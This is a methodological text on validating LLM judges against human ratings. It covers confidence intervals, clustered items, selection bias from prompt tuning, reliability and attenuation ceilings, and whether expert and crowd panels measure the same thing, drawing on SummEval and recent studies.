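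Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, worked out their sample size before collecting ratings. They studied how often models abandon a correct medical answer when a user makes a false claim, and used a judge to label 1.2 million trials. They wanted to show that Cohen's κ between the judge and people was above 0.60, assuming that it was really 0.80 or more. This is a much more useful check on a judge than testing whether κ is above zero. It required about 173 independent items, but their trials were not independent, so they needed considerably more.

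### Items that come in clusters

The Fisher interval assumes that each item is a separate draw. Often it isn't, because several replies continue the same conversation or answer the same question. If a judge misunderstands a question, it is likely to misjudge all the replies to it, so the tenth reply adds less information than the first. A common correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

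Here m is the number of items per cluster, and the ICC is the intraclass correlation from the previous section, now measuring how similar items in the same cluster are. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size.

Ping and colleagues used a validation set with 48 trials for each of ten medical questions. They assumed an ICC of 0.05, which gives a design effect of 1 + 47 × 0.05 = 3.35. Using two raters per trial reduced the variance by a quarter, so they needed 173 × 3.35 × 0.75, or about 435 trials. They used 480 and reached a κ of 0.866.

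The required number of trials depends heavily on the assumed ICC of 0.05. With an ICC of 0.2, the same formula would require about 1,350 trials. Ping and colleagues computed their intervals with a bootstrap that draws whole questions, which is the right way to handle clusters, but ten questions is a small number to draw from. They would have learned more about how the judge handles medicine in general by using more questions with fewer trials each.

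If the 50 DailyDialog samples came from 50 conversations, clustering is not a concern. But if they were five replies to each of ten conversations, with an ICC of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8 and the effective sample size about 28. The interval around 0.34 would run from about −0.04 to 0.63.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) reports an interval and shows how much clusters can complicate one. Xu altered the internal activity of language models to make them explain things by analogy, and a judge scored the quality of the analogies. To validate the judge, 15 people rated explanations of 30 concepts under three conditions: an ordinary prompt, an ordinary prompt with the altered activity, and an explicit request for an analogy. Xu averaged the 1,318 ratings into 90 scores, which avoided counting 15 opinions of one explanation as 15 items. Spearman's ρ between the human averages and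 the judge's scores was 0.663, with a bootstrap interval of 0.534 to 0.763.

The Fisher method gives almost the same interval, 0.53 to 0.77, because both calculations treat the 90 explanations as independent. But the explanations cover only 30 concepts, with three for each. If the three explanations of a concept added no more information than one, the effective sample size would be 30 and the interval would be 0.40 to 0.83. The correct interval is probably wider than the first and narrower than the second, and Xu could estimate it by resampling concepts instead of single explanations.

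People also rated the two conditions very differently, giving ordinary explanations an average of 1.32 and those with a requested analogy 3.80. Part of the 0.663 therefore reflects the judge's ability to tell an explanation with an analogy from one without. Xu needed little more than that, but the result is less reassuring for someone who wants to rank two analogies.

Xu also reports ρ for each of three models, with 30 items per model. It ranged from 0.502 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.807 for Qwen-2.5-14B. Xu suggests that Llama's explanations differed less from each other, which would lower the correlation. This is plausible, but the confidence intervals overlap (about 0.17 to 0.73 for Llama and 0.63 to 0.90 for Qwen), so some of the gap may be due to chance.

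### Scores from 1 to 5

The Fisher interval also assumes normally distributed scores, which whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can't be. How much this matters depends on how the ratings are distributed. *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) found that Fisher's method included the true correlation about as often as it should on normal data, but that all the tested methods missed it too often on log-normal data, which have a long tail of high values. Ratings spread fairly evenly over five points have no such tail, but ratings that are nearly all 5, with an occasional 1, are riskier because a few items determine most of the correlation.

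Rank correlations are safer. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) simulated intervals for them on continuous and discrete data, and coverage was generally close to the intended 90%. The main exceptions were small samples with a strong correlation. Fisher's conversion helped in those cases, and the paper recommends it as the default. The simulations used independent items, so they don't show whether coverage holds when items are clustered. For Spearman's ρ, a common adjustment multiplies the standard error by √(1 + ρ²/2). If the unnamed coefficient in the appendix by Gandhi and colleagues is Spearman's, this adjustment barely changes the interval around 0.34, which becomes 0.06 to 0.57.

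The bootstrap doesn't assume normal scores, but it can also be unreliable with small samples because it only resamples the items already collected. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran extensive simulations of AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against using bootstrap intervals at that size. Arawjo's accompanying software doesn't report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. The advice is mostly about average scores and differences between systems, so it may not apply to correlations. With 50 items, it makes sense to calculate both a Fisher and a bootstrap interval and to be wary of the result if they disagree.

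Twelve items are too few for either. Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026), in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge practice consultations between medical students and patients. Six annotators rated 12 of these dialogues, two per dialogue:

| Dimension | Agreement between people (ICC) | Pearson's r with judge | Spearman's ρ with judge |
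|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.131 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fluency | −0.134 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Coherence | −0.040 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

For coherence, the judge's correlation with the average human rating was statistically significant (r = 0.76), although the human raters did not agree with each other (ICC = −0.040). If their ratings were pure noise, no judge could predict the average of two of them. One possible explanation is an outlier, since Pearson's r is much higher than Spearman's ρ, as one would expect if both the judge and the human raters scored one or two dialogues far lower than the rest. Another is that the raters agreed better than the ICC suggests, because an ICC from 12 dialogues is very uncertain and the true value could be as high as about 0.5. The correlation is also uncertain, with an interval of 0.33 to 0.93 even assuming normality.

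Bonzi and colleagues conclude that agreement on the three dimensions is limited, and they call their findings preliminary. They suggest that their judge is more reliable at filling in the examination checklist. However, on 67 recorded dialogues, its checklist scores correlated with those of human evaluators at a ρ of only 0.33, with an interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.53. The correlation rose to 0.82 when they left out some types of examination, such as those where students had to analyse documents. There may be good reasons why these are harder for the judge, but a subset chosen after seeing the results will often look better than the whole.

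Dividing a small sample into smaller ones creates similar problems. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for longer conversations, reports that its judge's empathy scores correlated with human averages at 0.96 to 0.99 for three chatbots. These figures come from a pilot study of 59 rated turns from nine chatbots, an average of six to seven each. The annotators could also see the judge's scores while rating, which the paper acknowledges as a risk. Seeing a score can draw annotators toward it, and rating more turns would not remove that effect.

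### The best of ten prompts

All these intervals are for a judge the researcher chose before seeing the ratings. If the researcher used the same ratings to pick the best of several prompts, the interval is centred on an estimate that is too high.

Suppose ten prompts all have a true correlation of 0.34 with human ratings. On a sample of 50 items, their measured correlations will vary by chance around 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.146 on the z scale. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, at z = 0.354 + 1.54 × 0.146 = 0.579, or a correlation of about 0.52. The researcher would report that prompt engineering had raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.52, even though the true correlation had not changed.

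In practice the errors are not independent, since all the prompts are tested on the same items and against the same human ratings. If the errors correlate at 0.75, the excess on the z scale is half as large and the best prompt scores about 0.44. Prompts also differ in quality, so some of the improvement is usually real, but the 50 items used for choosing can't show how much.

If Gandhi and colleagues used these 50 samples to choose their final prompt from ten equally good ones, the true correlation would be about 0.24 rather than 0.34 if errors were correlated at 0.75, and about 0.13 if they were independent. If they developed the prompt on other samples, this correction doesn't apply. The selection is clearer in their choice of dimensions. They kept the two that scored highest on the 50 samples, so new samples would probably give somewhat lower correlations for both.

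The remedy is to tune the judge on one set of items and validate it on another. Researchers who train models have long kept separate test data, but Arawjo notes that systems for building LLM judges rarely do. Splitting 50 items in half would leave only 25 for validation, and the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.34 would then run from −0.06 to 0.65. A better plan is to develop the prompt on items that the researchers rate themselves and save the panel's ratings for a single final test.

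Cross-validation uses scarce ratings more efficiently. The researcher chooses the best prompt on 40 items, tests it on the other ten, and repeats this with a different ten held out until every item has been used for testing. This works if a program chooses from a fixed list of prompts, but not if a person has been rewriting the prompt after reading the judge's mistakes, because that person has already seen all 50 items.

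### Few items with more than one rater

To save money, researchers often have one person rate most items and a second person rate only some of them. Agreement between the two people indicates how much agreement to expect from the judge, but it can be measured only on the small sample they both rated, while the judge's agreement with people is measured on a large one.

*ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its judge picked the same figure as a human annotator in 72.4% of 2,990 comparisons where the person had a clear preference. A bootstrap that resampled whole tasks gives an interval of 70.7% to 74.1%. Two annotators agreed in only 59.1% of cases, but just 154 pairs had more than one annotator, so a simple interval for this figure runs from about 51% to 67%. The judge's agreement rate is still higher, but the comparison is fair only if the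 59.1% also leaves out ties. When the paper counted ties as a third possible answer, the judge's agreement with people fell to between 51% and 53%.

The same problem affects *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, where the κ of 0.54 between two experts on what became of a disputed claim rests on 100 responses. Its interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.7, so its closeness to the judge's 0.52 may be partly luck. Where both experts chose the same one of four outcomes, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. That rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the outcomes into keeping or dropping the claim, so the judge evidently identified whether a model had given in more reliably than the exact outcome.

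A researcher is more likely to accept a judge wrongly when two people have both labelled only a few of the items. Suppose the true κ is 0.60 between the two people and 0.50 between the judge and each person, and a third of all agreement would occur by chance. The researcher measures the judge on 320 items and accepts it if its κ is at least as high as the one between the people. By a rough calculation, the researcher would wrongly accept the judge about 3% of the time if both people labelled all 320 items, about 10% if they both labelled only 100, and about 22% if they both labelled only 30.

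Having few raters also limits what a sample can show. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates each rater's typical errors and tries to separate experts from crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) without being told which is which. On a set of news summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers, the two groups had recognisable patterns of error. With only one rater from each group, the patterns were barely distinguishable, and the paper concludes that its method needs at least two raters per group.

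Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, find that about 100 items are often enough to decide whether a judge can replace a human annotator. Every item needs ratings from at least three people, so 100 items means at least 300 human ratings for each dimension. Different people can rate different items, because the test resamples both the items and the ratings within each item.

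## Human disagreement and the highest correlation a judge can reach

Rating more items makes the estimate of a correlation more precise, but it doesn't remove the noise in the human ratings. If people would score the same replies somewhat differently next week, part of each rating is chance, which no judge can predict, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with the ratings at less than 1. Psychologists developed a way to calculate this limit more than a century ago, and it requires only an estimate of how reliable the ratings are.

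### Reliability and attenuation

Each human rating can be treated as the item's true score plus an error. "True" is a modest word here: it means the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, whether or not they are right. Reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from true scores:

reliability = σ²_true / (σ²_true + σ²_error)

If two raters make independent errors of about the same size, the correlation between their ratings equals the reliability of a single rating. Researchers can therefore estimate that reliability by having two people rate the same items.

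A judge's scores also contain errors, because a model often gives different scores when it runs twice. Independent errors leave the covariance between human and judge scores unchanged but increase the spread of both. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, it shrinks:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of human ratings × reliability of judge's scores)

Noise in the ratings lowers the observed correlation, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.80 and the reliabilities are 0.50 for the people and 0.90 for the judge, the observed correlation will be about 0.54. A perfect judge has a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, so the highest correlation it can reach, called the correlation ceiling, is the square root of the human reliability, here 0.71. Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the judge's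 correlation with noise-free human ratings.

Reliability depends on the items as well as the raters. A panel's ratings will be less reliable for 50 similar replies than for 50 very different ones, even if its errors are the same size, because σ²_true is smaller for the similar replies.

### Averaging several raters

Averaging the ratings of k people divides the error variance by k and leaves the true variance as it was. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula, in which r₁ is the reliability of one rating:

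reliability of the mean = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

A few extra raters can make human ratings much more reliable. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent meaning in an interpretable form, the reliability of a single rating was 0.25 to 0.40, depending on the condition. With eight ratings per item, reliability was 0.72 to 0.84, so the highest correlation a judge could reach was 0.85 to 0.92.

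*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used ratings of how safe streets look in images, which were even noisier. It estimates a ceiling of 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. The ceiling for the ratings it actually collected was 0.737. Correcting for that ceiling raises its model's correlation from 0.262 to 0.355, so most of the model's shortfall did not come from noisy ratings.

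The right measure of reliability depends on whether the same people rated every item. If they did, a strict rater lowers all the averages equally, which doesn't change their correlation with the judge's scores. Researchers can then use the version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) that measures only consistency. If different people rated different items, an item may get a low average only because its raters were strict. Researchers then need a version that counts strictness as error, such as the ICC(1,k) that *SCRIBE* uses.

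### Estimating the ceiling from the spread of ratings

Most reliability coefficients assume that every item has the same number of ratings and the same amount of noise, but real datasets often meet neither condition. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a correlation ceiling, ρ-Perfect, that requires neither assumption.

Cumlin defines a perfect predictor as one that gives each item its expected mean rating. Call its predictions Ŷ and the observed mean ratings Y. The difference between them is pure noise and unrelated to Ŷ, so the covariance of Y and Ŷ is simply the variance of Ŷ. Their correlation is then

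ρ-Perfect = √[Var(Ŷ) / Var(Y)]

Var(Y) is the variance of the mean ratings across items. It equals Var(Ŷ) plus the average noise variance of a mean rating. Nobody can observe Ŷ, but researchers can estimate the noise variance from the disagreement within each item. They divide the variance of each item's ratings by the number of ratings, then average the results over all items. Subtracting this average from Var(Y) gives an estimate of Var(Ŷ).

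Four items with three ratings each are far too few in practice but show the steps:

| Item | Ratings | Mean | Variance of ratings | Noise in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2, 5, 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The variance of the four means is 1.67 and the average noise is 0.5, so Var(Ŷ) is 1.17. The ceiling is √(1.17/1.67), or 0.84.

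To check the method, Cumlin used the fact that squaring ρ-Perfect should give the correlation between two independent rounds of rating. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that people had rated twice, and so split the raters of four existing datasets into random halves, calculated ρ-Perfect from one half, and compared its square with the correlation between the halves:

| Dataset | Items | Ratings per item | ρ-Perfect squared | Correlation between halves |
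|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality) | 4,974 | 8 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens (films) | 1,349 | 74 on average | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 20,100 | 18 on average | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP (emotional intensity of music) | 60 | 57 on average | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The match is close except on SOMOS, where it was exact when Cumlin split each clip's ratings instead of splitting the raters. On MovieLens, where each film has between 5 and 583 ratings, ICC(2,k) gave 0.898, much higher than the actual correlation of 0.728.

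Because both halves come from the same study, the test can't detect a bias that all the raters share, such as a liking for long replies. The bias appears in both halves and counts as true score. ρ-Perfect can also be too low when one small panel rates everything, since it treats differences in raters' strictness as noise. Subtracting each rater's average rating before the calculation avoids this.

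Cumlin also shows how to use the ceiling to diagnose a model. DNSMOS Pro, which predicts the quality of speech recordings, correlated with human ratings at 0.873 on a set of 2,500 clips, where the ceiling was 0.954. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392 and the ceiling to 0.701. The model therefore reached 92% of the ceiling on the full set but only 56% on the distorted clips. Noisier ratings explain some of the fall in correlation, but the model is also worse at judging these clips.

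Cumlin advises using at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. Even at that minimum, the estimated ceiling is only approximate. An estimate of 0.84, for example, would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.91, based on a standard calculation that assumes normally distributed noise.

### A ceiling for intentionality

The 50 samples that Gandhi and colleagues used would just meet Cumlin's minimum, but readers can't calculate the highest correlation a judge could reach on intentionality without knowing how many raters there were and how closely they agreed. Ratings from a related task give an idea of how low that limit might be.

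In *A Collection of Pragmatic-Similarity Judgments over Spoken Dialog Utterances* (Ward and Marco, 2024), nine listeners rated how similar the two clips were in each of 220 pairs. Each pair was a short remark from a recorded conversation and a re-enactment of it. The listeners judged similarity in "overall feeling, tone, and intent" on a continuous scale from 1 to 5. The average correlation between two listeners was 0.45.

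If ratings of intentionality were equally reliable, the 0.34 that Claude achieved would correct as follows:

| Ratings per item | Reliability | Ceiling | 0.34 corrects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

These figures are only illustrative, since the true reliability is unknown and the tasks differ, but they show how much depends on the missing number of raters. Noise could account for about a quarter of the gap between 0.34 and a perfect score if there was one rater, but hardly any of it if there were nine. Even with one rater, Claude would be well below the highest correlation a judge could reach.

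The correction doesn't reduce the sampling error either. The 95% interval around 0.34 runs from 0.07 to 0.56, and dividing both ends by 0.67 widens it to 0.10 to 0.84.

Agreement also varied within Ward and Marco's study. In the first session, correlations between pairs of listeners ranged from 0.18 to 0.80. The average correlation was 0.72 in a second session with new clips and 0.66 in a third, in Spanish. Ward and Marco attribute part of the improvement to experience, but the listener who had agreed least with the others did not return for the second session. That listener had given mostly whole numbers on a scale that allowed decimals. The listeners also sometimes stopped to compare their ratings, which may have made their errors more alike and raised their agreement above what independent raters would reach. With a reliability of 0.72, the highest correlation a judge could reach with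 a single rating would be 0.85, and an observed correlation of 0.34 would correct to only 0.40.

Some of the disagreement came from people weighing different things. In pilot sessions, one listener paid most attention to how fast the speakers talked and another to how the utterances ended, while others were swayed by tone, confidence or intention. Ward and Marco decided to accept these differences instead of training listeners to judge alike. Agreement was also generally lower when the two clips used different words, and leaving those pairs out of the second session raised its average from 0.72 to 0.80. A chatbot's reply rarely repeats the words a person used, so agreement on chatbot replies may be closer to agreement on those pairs. But people reading DailyDialog don't have to interpret voices.

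Ratings of written interpretations have been similarly noisy. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, people rated how accurately models interpreted a speaker's remarks and how well they preserved the nuances. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, which limits a judge's correlation with a single rater to 0.70 to 0.74.

A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more ratings per item. Suppose the budget covers 150 ratings, one rating has a reliability of 0.45, and the judge's true corrected correlation is 0.50. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the corrected correlation is about 0.11 with 150 items rated once, 0.13 with 75 rated twice and 0.14 with 50 rated three times. More items are slightly better if the reliability is already known. But researchers usually don't know the reliability and can't estimate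 it from single ratings, so two or three ratings per item are generally worth the small loss of precision.

### One expert against another, or against the average

Researchers often compare how well a judge correlates with people to how well people correlate with each other. In their study of business decisions, Ozturk Birim and colleagues found that Claude's scores correlated at 0.715 with the mean of 16 managers' scores. They compare this with the average correlation between two managers, 0.158, and conclude that the judge follows the managers' shared opinion more consistently "than any single expert aligns with another". This is wrong even by their own figures, because the best-matched pair of managers correlated at 0.88.

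The larger problem is that the two averages measure different things. Claude had to predict the mean of 16 people, in which most of the noise cancels out, while each manager had to predict one other manager, noise included. A fairer benchmark is the correlation between one manager and the mean of the other 15. If the managers are interchangeable, its expected value is

√(r₁ × reliability of the mean of the others)

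With r₁ = 0.158, the mean rating of 15 managers has a reliability of 0.74, so one manager's ratings should correlate with it at about √(0.158 × 0.74), or 0.34. Claude's 0.715 is about twice that, whereas it is about four and a half times r₁.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) provides a check on this formula. In that study, 80 people rated the fluency of 140 samples of second-language speech. The reliability was 0.371 for one rater and 0.979 for the mean of all 80, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the consensus. The measured correlation was 0.62.

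Claude's advantage over a typical manager is probably real. Treating the 40 pairs of scores as independent gives an interval of 0.52 to 0.84 around 0.715, and even the lower end is above 0.34. But the scores come from only ten decisions, so the correct interval is wider. The managers also differed too much to be interchangeable, and some pairs correlated negatively. Ozturk Birim and colleagues could have avoided assuming that managers were interchangeable by directly correlating each manager's scores with the mean of the others' scores.

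Outperforming a single manager is also an easy test when managers agree so little. The ceiling on a perfect judge's correlation with the mean rating of all 16 managers is the square root of that mean's reliability, or about 0.87. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) report both the average correlation of one rater with the mean of the others and the ceiling for a perfect predictor, so readers can see whether a model only matches a typical rater or comes close to the best possible. They note that a model can occasionally exceed either figure through sampling noise.

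### Items on which people agree and disagree

A single correlation for the whole sample mixes clear items with contested ones. Elangovan and colleagues separated them. One of their datasets was MNLI, in which five people label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, comparing people with each other and the majority label from Claude 3 Sonnet with the human majority:

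| Items | People with each other | Judge with human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unanimous (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Under 80% agreement (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge falls short of human raters on items where they all agree but makes up for it on items where they disagree, so overall it appears to match them. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels create much of the impression that judges perform like people.

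In a simulation, even random labels could appear to agree with people as well as people agree with each other, provided enough items were contested. When two people label an item differently, a random label can't agree with them less than they agree with each other, because it matches either one of them or neither.

Part of the gap on unanimous items, however, comes from how the items were selected. Choosing items on which five people agreed guarantees that their agreement is 1.00, but a sixth person would not always match them. If each person has a 90% chance of choosing the usual label, all five will choose it 59% of the time, and a sixth will choose another label for a tenth of those items. A fair test would compare the judge with a new annotator on the same items. The overall figures also have the same problem as in the managers' case, since they compare the judge with a majority but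 compare people with other individuals.

Attenuation should lower a judge's correlation with human ratings on items where people disagree, but the evidence for this is mixed. Elangovan and colleagues also used SummEval, a set of news summaries scored by three experts. For relevance, Spearman's ρ between the model Mistral Large and the median expert was 0.71 where the experts were unanimous and 0.42 where all three gave different scores. For coherence, it fell only from 0.62 to 0.57. The difference for relevance may also come partly from the spread of scores, because people tend to agree more on very good and very bad texts than on those in between.

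The choice of reference matters most on the contested items. Mistral's correlation of 0.42 for relevance was with the median of the three experts' scores. Its correlation with the scores of one expert at a time was only 0.19.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

The attenuation formula also includes the judge's reliability, which researchers can measure by running the same prompt several times. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on several benchmarks. On SummaC, where the judge labels a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source, α between a model's runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On the paired chatbot answers of MT-Bench, even Qwen 3 reached only 0.56 and gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the examples.

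Taking the majority vote of three runs raised all three models' accuracy on SummaC by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that accuracy fell when they switched off random sampling so that the model always gives the same answer. The drops were under one point and no larger than the normal variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that switching off sampling does harm, but clearer evidence that it doesn't help. Averaging several answers reduces the effect of the judge's uncertainty, which a single fixed answer hides.

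The Spearman-Brown formula applies to repeated runs of a judge as well as to human raters. Suppose Claude's intentionality scores came from one run each and two runs would correlate at 0.5. Averaging five runs would increase the reliability from 0.50 to 0.83 and the expected correlation with the human ratings from 0.34 to about 0.44. If two runs already correlated at 0.95, averaging would barely increase either.

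A judge can agree with itself and still be consistently wrong, and more runs would not correct that kind of error. Elangovan and colleagues found that, on the coherence of SummEval summaries, Claude 3 Sonnet was more consistent with itself than Mistral was (α of 0.83 against 0.78) but agreed much less with the experts (0.24 against 0.49). Mistral also erred consistently, almost never giving a 5 for coherence although the median expert score was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

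### When correcting for noise is misleading

Researchers should not compare a corrected correlation with an uncorrected one. If one person rated the DailyDialog samples, intentionality's correlation is 0.51 after correction. This does not mean it met the same standard as the two dimensions Gandhi and colleagues accepted, because the correlations for those two, both above 0.5, were uncorrected and would also rise if corrected. The comparison is fair only if researchers correct every dimension using its own reliability.

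Correcting for the judge's noise is usually a mistake if the judge will run only once per item, because the corrected correlation describes an average over infinitely many runs, which nobody will use. A developer who plans to average five runs should validate that average and correct only for noise in the human ratings.

The correction also becomes unstable when people barely agree. With an observed correlation of 0.50 and an estimated reliability of 0.20, the corrected value is 1.12, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. In the French study of medical consultations, the reliability for coherence was below zero, so the correction could not be calculated. Dividing by a small, uncertain number can make almost any judge look good, so low reliability on a small sample is a reason to collect better ratings.

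The formula treats all disagreement as random error. If two people understand a remark differently and would each give it the same rating again next week, their disagreement isn't random. The "true score" is then the average of their opinions, which may be an opinion nobody holds. A judge that perfectly matched one of the two people would look mediocre when compared with that average.

High reliability can also mislead, because it shows only that similar raters would produce similar scores. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examines two panels whose average ratings are both reliable but measure different things. Correcting for noise cannot detect this problem.

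## Whose ratings, and items with more than one defensible rating

Ratings can be highly reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what they are meant to measure. Suppose five people are asked to rate the coherence of news summaries, but all respond to how interesting the news is. Their ratings will agree closely but measure coherence poorly. If an LLM judge scores coherence well, its scores will correlate poorly with the panel's ratings.

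### Two panels that rated the same summaries

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), two panels rated the same 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems had written for 100 news articles. Both panels had the same instructions and scored coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. Three experts formed one panel. All had written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk formed the other, with five rating each summary. They needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate to take part, and earned about $12 an hour.

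In the first round, the experts agreed with each other slightly less than the crowdworkers did (Krippendorff's α of 0.41 against 0.49). The experts then reviewed the scores on which they differed by more than two points, this time seeing each other's scores, and α rose to 0.71. The crowdworkers had no second round. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each panel's scores and found that the correlation between the two sets of averages was close to zero.

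One summary contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since its facts were right. The crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Another summary was well written and got 5.0 from the experts on every dimension, but only 3.4 to 3.8 from the crowdworkers.

Researchers who use SummEval have generally kept the expert ratings and dropped the others. *HaRiM+* (2022) defends this choice partly on the grounds that the experts agreed more in the second round. But better agreement is evidence of reliability, not validity, and the experts reached it partly by looking at each other's scores.

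Narayanan used both panels to validate the same judges, which were six sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The judges didn't write out a score. Narayanan took the probability that the model assigned to each digit from 1 to 5 and calculated the weighted average. The correlations for the largest model were:

| Dimension | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowdworker with the other four |
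|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge would have looked fairly good in a paper that used only the experts' ratings and useless in one that used only the crowdworkers' ratings. Both papers could truthfully have called their figure "correlation with human ratings".

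Neither sampling error nor noise in the human ratings can explain the gap. It was at least 0.4 on every dimension, with 95% intervals far from zero. The average of five crowdworkers' ratings had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83, and the average of three experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.71 to 0.96. Correcting for noise raises the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers on coherence only from 0.030 to 0.033.

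A better judge would probably not have matched the crowd's ratings more closely. The experts' average predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. As model size increased 64-fold, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, although the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The average correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size.

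Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 between the crowdworkers' overall scores and the experts'. This is evidence against Fabbri and colleagues' suspicion that the crowdworkers let an overall impression of each summary determine all four scores, because their overall scores should then have at least resembled the experts'. No dimension of the crowdworkers' scores correlated with summary length at more than 0.09, so they weren't simply rewarding long or short summaries.

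### Where the variation in ratings comes from

Narayanan found a difference between the panels by calculating how much of the variance in their ratings came from differences between systems. The measure is called η² (eta squared):

η² = Σ n_g(x̄_g − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The items are divided into groups, here one for each system. n_g is the number of items in group g, x̄_g is their average rating, and x̄ is the average of all the ratings. η² is 1 if ratings differ only between groups and 0 if all groups have the same average.

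Suppose two systems each summarise two articles, and two panels rate the results:

| Summary | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System A, article 1 | 4 | 2 |
| System A, article 2 | 5 | 4 |
| System B, article 1 | 2 | 3 |
| System B, article 2 | 3 | 5 |

For Panel 1, η² is 0.8 when the summaries are grouped by system and 0.2 when they are grouped by article. For Panel 2, these values are reversed. The correlation between the two panels' ratings is exactly zero, even though the members of each panel might agree perfectly. Panel 1's ratings are much more useful for deciding which system is better.

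In SummEval, differences between systems accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' average ratings, depending on the dimension, but about 1% of the variance in the crowdworkers' average ratings. A random division of the summaries into 16 groups would also account for about 1%, so the crowdworkers' ratings had no detectable connection to which system wrote the summary. Differences between articles accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% by chance. Narayanan concludes that the crowdworkers responded to properties shared by all the summaries of an article.

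The article accounts for only a small part of what the crowdworkers agreed on, since about 83% of the variance in their average ratings was reliable. Most of their agreement was therefore about individual summaries, yet it was almost unrelated to which system wrote the summary or how the experts rated it. That is odd because the systems differed greatly in quality, with the experts' average coherence ratings ranging from 2.28 for the worst system to 4.18 for the best.

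A clerical error could produce the same pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other and their ratings would still depend on the article, but the ratings would no longer be related to which system wrote the summary or to the experts' ratings. Narayanan verified the data by reproducing the published α values, but such a mix-up would not change α. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it is worth ruling out before drawing conclusions about crowdworkers.

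Ratings can also pass the η² check without being valid. Summary length differed strongly between systems (η² of 0.34), so a panel that only counted words would have passed. A higher η² does not mean better ratings. The largest judge averaged 0.40 and the experts 0.27, but part of the judge's figure came from length.

The right grouping depends on what the ratings are for. A reward has to distinguish between replies to the same conversation, so human ratings of intentionality that varied mainly between conversations would be a poor guide for choosing a reward, even if the raters agreed well. Checking whether the ratings vary this way would require ratings of several replies per conversation.

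Narayanan examined 13 resources, and only SummEval had everything the comparison required, including separate ratings of the same items from two identifiable panels. Some of the others merge all raters' scores into one, which would hide any difference between panels.

### People or procedure

Narayanan tested one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template, so other judges and tasks may show smaller gaps. It is also unclear whether expertise caused the gap, because only the experts had a second round in which they saw each other's scores. Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work.

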